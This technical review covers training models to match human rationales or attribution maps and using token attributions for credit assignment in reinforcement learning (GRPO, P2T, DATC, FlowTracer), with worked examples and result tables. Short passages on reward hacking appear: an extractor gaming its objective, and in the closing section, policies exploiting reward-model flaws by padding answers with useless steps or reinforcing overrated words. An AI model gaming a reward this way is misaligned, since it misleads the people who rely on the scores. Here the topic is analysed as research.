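They also tested contrast sets, in which small edits to a text change its correct label. A classifier gets credit only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. On IMDB, this score rose from 73.9% to 81.3% with attention and mean absolute error. A classifier that relied on the wrong words should often fail when only the decisive words change, so the higher score suggests that the classifier relied more on the right words. But the classifier may also have improved overall, since accuracy on the unedited reviews rose too, from 88.4% to 91.5%.

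Joshi and colleagues replaced human rationales for individual texts with lists of sentiment words, and marked every word in a text that appeared on a list. With gradient times input and mean absolute error, accuracy on Movies was 95.8% with word lists and 95.5% with individual rationales. So the benefit doesn't seem to depend on marking exactly which words decided each label. Word lists did less well on artificial tests of particular language skills.

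The learned extractor, a separately trained component that produces the attributions, did badly in several settings. With one distance measure, accuracy on Movies fell to 74.7%. Joshi and colleagues had trained the extractor to match human rationales but not to be faithful, because faithfulness training required too much compute. Such an extractor can hack the objective by learning to pick out the words humans marked without describing what the classifier does.

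In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) later trained BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo to match their attention weights to rationales on six datasets. The training improved BERT's classification of arguments on new topics, but its effect varied with the task and the model. The researchers had expected rationales to help most when they contained enough information to predict the label on their own, but found no such link.

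Kamp and colleagues also review earlier experiments, whose results were similarly uneven. One group reported gains of 0.4% to 3% on three tasks, and another reduced unintended gender bias in hate speech detection. A third used eye-tracking data to guide models that work out what a pronoun refers to, and mostly found no improvement.

### Guiding vision transformers away from the background

Training classifiers to match attributions has worked most clearly on images, where the unwanted evidence is easier to define. For example, a classifier may recognise a cow partly by the green field behind it and then fail when the cow stands on a beach.

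Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned vision transformers with three losses. The first pushes the attribution of background patches towards 0, the second pushes that of the object's patches towards 1, and the third makes the model more confident in the class it already predicts. Without the third loss, the attributions come to resemble the object's outline, but accuracy collapses. The explanation loss similarly competed with classification in text.

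The attributions come from a method that combines attention weights with gradients. Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, with outlines of the objects. Averaged over seven models, accuracy changed as follows:

| Test images | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | −0.8 |
| ImageNet-A, natural photographs that models often get wrong | +5.8 |
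| ObjectNet, objects in varied positions and settings | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 |

The small gain on sketches supports the idea that the models had learned to ignore backgrounds, because sketches often have none. Outlines found automatically worked about as well as outlines made by people. The new attributions also matched object outlines better, but the models were trained to produce that match, so the accuracy on unfamiliar images is stronger evidence.

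Chefer and colleagues compared their method with two older ones that penalise plain gradients on the background. For one standard model, ViT-B, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.0% to 24.1% with their method, and to 17.5% and 18.9% with the older ones. The comparison doesn't establish whether the larger gain came from an attribution method better suited to transformers, because the older methods also had no loss that rewarded attention to the object, used a different classification loss, and were hard to tune.

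LRP has also served as a training signal. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalises LRP relevance on image backgrounds, at the input and in a few hidden layers. The hidden-layer penalties are meant to help training converge, and limiting them to a few layers saves computation. On text, such penalties could have the same problem as attention guidance, because the vector at a marked word may already contain information from unmarked words.

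*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) replaces the outline of the whole object with the parts that identify it, such as a bird's wings and long beak. A language model proposes the parts for each class, and a segmentation model finds them in the images. Fine-tuning again uses 1,500 images, and pushes AttnLRP's relevance towards those parts and away from everything else. Elisha and colleagues report better accuracy on five sets of unfamiliar images, including for classes left out of the fine-tuning, with little or no loss on ordinary images.

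They chose LRP because its relevances add up to the model's output, which they say makes the maps a faithful redistribution of the prediction. But this property, called completeness, is a weak test of faithfulness, and AttnLRP doesn't fully satisfy it because some relevance is lost at the softmax. The update rule printed in the paper is also much simpler than AttnLRP's. It passes relevance from layer to layer in proportion to attention weights alone, without value vectors or feed-forward networks. If the code follows that rule, the guide is closer to rollout than to LRP, and training has again succeeded with a global guide that isn't especially faithful.

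Images and text may differ because of what the targets leave out. The background of a photograph is often irrelevant to the class, and it changes between datasets. In a review, the unmarked words include negations, names and the grammatical words that connect the others. Suppressing them removes information that a good classifier needs.

### Training on a cheap guide, auditing with an expensive one

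Training on DecompX takes so much compute that one compromise is to train on a guide that needs less, then check a sample of texts with DecompX. Ferreira and colleagues did essentially this, and the check revealed a problem that didn't show up in the guide's own scores.

The audit takes little computation for short texts. Training one SST-2 classifier for 25 epochs takes about as much computation as 520,000 forward passes. Running DecompX on all 872 development sentences would take about as much as 19,000, less than 4% of that. Training through DecompX would make the whole run take about 22 times as much computation. For long reviews, even the audit can run out of memory.

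The auditing method should have as little as possible in common with the guide. When Ferreira and colleagues trained on the explanation loss alone, with attention as the guide, ALTI's agreement with the rationales rose to 78.2, while DecompX's fell from 58.5 to 52.0. Someone who audited with ALTI would have concluded that the training had worked. This case is extreme because the models had not learned to classify, but ALTI's results were skewed in the same direction in every experiment with attention guidance.

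An audit also needs a comparison with ordinary classifiers trained from several seeds. DecompX's agreement had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across the ordinary classifiers, so a one-point rise in a single model means little. The 18-point rise under constrained rollout is very unlikely to be noise.

DecompX should not be the only check, because it can miss an unwanted word that the classifier uses only to direct attention. Deleting or replacing the unwanted words and rerunning the classifier would catch many such cases, and it takes one extra forward pass per text. The two checks have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a high score on either.

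An audit becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer trains 100 classifiers and keeps the one with the best DecompX score, that score has become a target too, and the chosen classifier may have scored best by luck or because DecompX doesn't detect its flaws. It would be safer to choose the classifier with one method and report the result of another on fresh texts.

A developer who only wants higher accuracy on unfamiliar reviews doesn't need an audit, because they can measure that accuracy directly. Joint training with attention may help even if the model still relies on the same words. But a developer whose hate speech classifier must not base its decisions on the names of ethnic groups does need one, because neither accuracy nor a heat map from the method that guided the training is enough to show that the classifier ignores those names.

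## Can attributions tell reinforcement learning which tokens deserve credit?

An explanation loss requires a differentiable attribution. Reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement by using attributions as fixed weights that determine how strongly training reinforces each token of an answer.

### One reward for a whole answer

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward usually comes once, at the end, from a program that checks the result or from a reward model, a second network trained to score answers. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each an advantage,

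$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Every token in the answer then gets the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem: GRPO can distinguish good answers from bad ones, but not good tokens from bad ones within an answer. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. Other rewards outweigh the penalty, so training reinforces the whole query, including the wrong column.

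*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this problem, describes spreading credit evenly across tokens as crude but workable for shorter answers. However, reasoning models write long answers. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem in a 2025 mathematics competition.

An attribution can supply a weight $w_t$ for each token. Leaving out some safeguards against large updates, the loss for an answer of $T$ tokens becomes

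$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t w_t\, A \,\log \pi(y_t),$$

where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$. GRPO sets every $w_t$ to 1. The weights are constants, so no gradient passes through the attribution, and the program computes it once per sampled answer. Frozen coefficients therefore cause none of the trouble they cause in an explanation loss, and even a plain ranking of the tokens will do.

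Long sequences remain an obstacle for DecompX. Storing its parts between two layers would take 1.6 terabytes for 23,000 tokens, even in a model as narrow as BERT-base. The methods below use gradients or attention, not ALTI or DecompX.

### From four scores to four weights

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra, you fool". The reward model gives this answer 4, the group's mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 2, so the advantage is 1. An attribution splits the reward of 4 into 6 for "Canberra", 1 for the comma, −1 for "you" and −2 for "fool". Several rules turn these scores into weights:

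| Rule | "Canberra" | "," | "you" | "fool" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spreading | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute values | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 3.43 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed scores | 6 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Softmax of the scores divided by 4 | 2.51 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The weights in every row average 1, but the rules differ in how they treat a token that lowered the reward of a good answer. Absolute values reinforce "fool" twice as strongly as the comma because "fool" had more effect on the score. Setting negative scores to zero neither reinforces nor discourages the insult, while signed scores discourage it. But signed weights can become very large. If "fool" had scored −5.9, the scores would add up to 0.1 and "Canberra" would get a weight of 240. Softmax avoids this, but it keeps every weight positive, so it still reinforces the insult a little.

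The choice matters even more for a bad answer. If the other sampled answers were correct and polite, this one might have an advantage of −1. Weighting tokens by absolute values would then penalize "Canberra" most. If we instead multiply the scores by the advantage before applying softmax, the weights become 0.23, 0.79, 1.30 and 1.68, and most of the penalty falls on the insult.

### Attributing the reward model's score

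Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use absolute values. Their method, P2T, starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a model's reasoning. P2T asks how much a step's score $R$ would change if a padding token replaced token $i$. Answering this exactly would take one forward pass per token, so P2T estimates it from the gradient:

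$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

Here $e_i$ is the token's input vector and $e_\varnothing$ is the padding token's. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all tokens. With a zero vector in place of $e_\varnothing$, this would be gradient times input. Each token in step $s$ then receives

$$R_i = R_s\,(1 + \eta\, w_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|},$$

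with $\eta = 0.5$, and P2T adds this reward to the answer's ordinary advantage.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO averaged 48.0% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Adding the step scores, spread evenly within each step, raised this to 50.6%, and P2T's weights raised it to 53.8%. Across five text-only settings, P2T beat GRPO by 2.5 to 9.4 points on average. GRPO had no process reward model in these comparisons, so the 3.2-point gain of P2T's weights over even spreading is the better measure of what attribution adds.

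That gain is surprisingly large for such a small change. The weights in a step add up to one, so in a 50-token step the average token's reward rises by only 1%. Even a token with all the influence gets 50% more. Accuracy stayed between 53.2% and 53.8% for every $\eta$ tested from 0.25 to 1. The reported averages don't include the spread across training runs.

Wu and colleagues also tried a signed version, which rewards tokens that raised the step's score and penalises those that lowered it. It reached 52.6%. They suggest that the positive and negative terms within a step don't balance.

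### Which updates would raise the reward?

A token can strongly affect the reward even when the model had no real alternative to it. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, therefore ask whether making a token more likely would raise the reward. Their method, DATC, uses the reward model's gradient to estimate how each candidate token at a position would change the score, and combines these estimates with the probabilities the trained model gave the candidates.

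In symbols, $g_t$ is the direction in which changing the model's logits at position $t$ would raise the reward fastest, and $k_t$ is the direction that makes the sampled token more likely. DATC's score is their dot product, $d_t = g_t \cdot k_t$. With only two candidates, this works out as

$$d_t = 2p\,(1-p)^2\,\Delta,$$

where $p$ is the sampled token's probability and $\Delta$ is its estimated advantage over the other candidate in reward, divided by $\sigma$. If $\Delta$ is 5, the score is 0.96 when $p$ is 0.6 but only 0.001 when $p$ is 0.99. P2T ignores these probabilities, so it could give both tokens the same weight.

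DATC standardises the scores within each answer, multiplies them by the answer's advantage and applies softmax. The resulting weights average 1, and those of tokens that take part in the reallocation stay between 0.25 and 4.

Hu and colleagues trained four models on 2,000 general instructions, with eight answers to each. The table gives win rates against reference answers, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

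| Model | AlpacaEval: GRPO | AlpacaEval: DATC | Arena-Hard: GRPO | Arena-Hard: DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

DATC added 5.7% to 9.1% to total GPU time. Its gains on Qwen3-14B-Instruct are smaller than the standard deviation across its three seeds, but its gains on the base version are large. Hu and colleagues used the base model to compare other ways of assigning credit, including RED, which credits each token with the change in the reward model's score from adding that token to the preceding text.

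| Credit rule, Qwen3-14B-Base | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Even spreading (GRPO) | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| P2T | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| RED | 13.2 | 22.3 |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each answer | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| DATC, sizes of $g_t$ and $k_t$ only | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The shuffled version is the most useful control because it keeps the same weights but puts them on the wrong tokens. It did worse than spreading credit evenly, so DATC's gain depends on where the weights go.

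The last row probably exaggerates the importance of direction. The product of the two sizes is never negative, but the program still multiplies it by the advantage, which is negative for a bad answer. The largest weights in a bad answer therefore go to the tokens with the smallest products, which tend to be those the model was nearly certain of, such as ordinary grammar. Discouraging these tokens up to four times as strongly as usual could easily wreck a model.

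P2T roughly tied with GRPO here, including in a human evaluation where seven people voted for the best of four answers to each of 120 prompts. DATC won 65% of the prompts, GRPO 17%, P2T 15% and RED 3%. P2T was built for step-by-step reasoning, but these tasks had one reward for the whole answer. If Hu and colleagues treated a 500-token answer as a single step, P2T's formula would raise the average token's reward by only 0.1%, which would explain the tie.

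### Following attention to the answer

FlowTracer, which Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, needs no reward model. It looks for the tokens through which information passes from the question to the final answer. First it averages attention weights over heads and the middle third of the layers, giving a strength $W_{ik}$ for the link from token $i$ to each later token $k$. Working backward from the answer, it then computes how much of each token's influence gets there and keeps only that part:

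$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}.$$

Suppose two reasoning tokens each attend to the question with weight 0.5, and the answer attends to the first token with weight 0.1 and the second with weight 0.4. Multiplying the weights along each path from question to answer gives strengths of 0.05 and 0.2, so 80% of the flow passes through the second token. Like attention rollout, this calculation ignores value vectors and feed-forward networks.

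FlowTracer multiplies the advantage of the top 40% of tokens by 1.5 and leaves the rest alone. The reward comes from checking the final answer. Dong and colleagues kept this recipe fixed and changed only how it chose the tokens. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base, with answers of up to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens:

| Tokens that get extra credit | 1K | 8K |
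|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Random | 39.6 | 50.9 |
| High entropy, where the model was unsure | 40.5 | 49.2 |
| Large gradients | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| High attention | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| High flow (FlowTracer) | 43.4 | 52.5 |

The random row rules out larger updates as the sole explanation for FlowTracer's gain. FlowTracer takes one extra forward pass and adds 2.1% to 4.5% to each training step.

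The result depends heavily on the settings. In the 1K test, choosing the top 20% or 60% of tokens instead of 40% cut the gain over GRPO from 4.0 points to 0.7 and 0.8, respectively. On Qwen3-4B-Base, doubling the credit of the chosen tokens lowered accuracy to 33.3%, below GRPO's 37.1%. Using the raw flow values as weights lowered it to 28.7%, because a few tokens account for most of the flow. The paper also reports identical results on all benchmarks for some of the other methods, such as random and high-entropy selection on Llama-3.1-8B. These look like copying errors, and they make the comparisons less reliable.

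Most of the benefit came from punctuation, line breaks and other delimiters. On the 4B model, extra credit for high-flow delimiters alone gave 38.8%, compared with 37.6% for content words and 39.4% for the full method. A line break may well gather information from the preceding step, but that doesn't make writing it a good decision. DATC instead leaves tokens such as line breaks and end markers at a weight of 1. *GRAIL* (2026), another gradient-based method, also needed special rules for delimiters and the end of the answer.

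### Would a more faithful attribution train better?

A direct test would train the same model with several attributions, change nothing else, and measure the faithfulness of each. None of these comparisons does all three. Dong and colleagues come close by holding the training recipe fixed. They also found that blocking attention to the 20% of tokens with the highest flow changed the final answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens. But they did not report the same test for high-attention or large-gradient tokens, so we can't tell whether more faithful rankings led to better models.

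In P2T's ablation, accuracy also varied with the replacement token. It was 53.8% with the padding token, 52.5% with the average of all token vectors, 51.4% with a zero vector and 50.3% with the marker that ends a turn. Wu and colleagues think the end marker does badly because it signals to the reward model that the response is complete. With a zero vector as the baseline, P2T becomes plain gradient times input, so the padding token improved on that method by 2.4 points. No one has measured whether it also gave more faithful scores.

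*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers a more promising comparison. One version of its method masks tokens and measures how much the model's answer distribution shifts. A lighter version estimates influence from gradients, which, according to *GRAIL*, it does by adding random noise to the token vectors. Both versions use their results for the same kind of reweighting, so they differ mainly in how directly they measure influence. The masking version isn't necessarily more faithful, though, because masking creates unusual text.

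In their study of language-model failures, Tan and colleagues suggest using LRP scores in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. An existing method weights DPO's tokens by gradients, but Tan and colleagues consider gradients noisy and less faithful than LRP. They did not test their suggestion, and it is unclear which number LRP should explain, because DPO has no separate reward model. Their heat maps explain why a model preferred one token to another, not why one whole answer is better than another.

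LRP would be simpler to try in P2T. If the replacement vector is zero, one could swap the ordinary gradient for the frozen gradient that reproduces LRP, with about the same amount of compute. Erasure tests on the reward model would show which scores were more faithful, and shuffled weights would be a control.

### Faithful to a flawed reward

The tokens that affect the reward model's score may not be the ones that make the answer good. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers containing the word "certainly", a faithful attribution will credit that word, and concentrated weights will reinforce it more strongly than even spreading would. A more faithful attribution could then make the trained model worse. The choice of reward model clearly matters for P2T, whose accuracy was 53.8%, 52.4% or 50.0% with three different ones. FlowTracer avoids this problem when a program can check the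 answer, though it can still put weight on the wrong tokens.

Attribution also holds the rest of the answer fixed, whereas a different token would often have led to different text. If a solution begins with "Let x = 3" and builds on it, replacing only the "3" produces nonsense. Zhang defines a token's causal credit as the expected difference in reward when the model continues from that token rather than from an alternative in the same state. Scores from reward models are only proxies for this unless checked against such continuations. VinePPO, an earlier method, samples continuations directly, but sampling eight at every position of a 1,000-token answer would require 8,000 extra continuations.

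Finer rewards also give a model more chances to exploit errors in those rewards. Suppose a wrong final answer has an advantage of −1 in P2T, but the process reward model gives one step 0.8. A token with all the influence in that step receives −1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.2, so training reinforces it. This is useful when the step is sound, but the process reward model can also give 0.8 to a flawed step that looks sound, and training then reinforces the mistake.

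Summing step scores also lets a model earn more credit by adding safe but useless steps. Two steps with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 total 1.0, and three useless steps at 0.9 each would raise the total to 3.7. PURE, a method in Zhang's survey, uses the lowest score instead, which stays at 0.1. DATC's weights always average 1, so they can't raise an answer's total credit this way, but DATC's advantage still comes from a reward model.

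Hu and colleagues' results suggest that such exploitation happens. On their reward model for Llama, the DATC-trained base model scored an average of 11.8, while the official instruction-tuned model scored −0.3 before any further training. But their AlpacaEval win rates were similar, at 12.6% and 11.5%, and the official model scored higher on multi-turn conversations, with 6.8 out of 10 compared with 5.8. The mismatch is milder with GRPO, which had a reward of 4.6 and a conversation score of 5.6.
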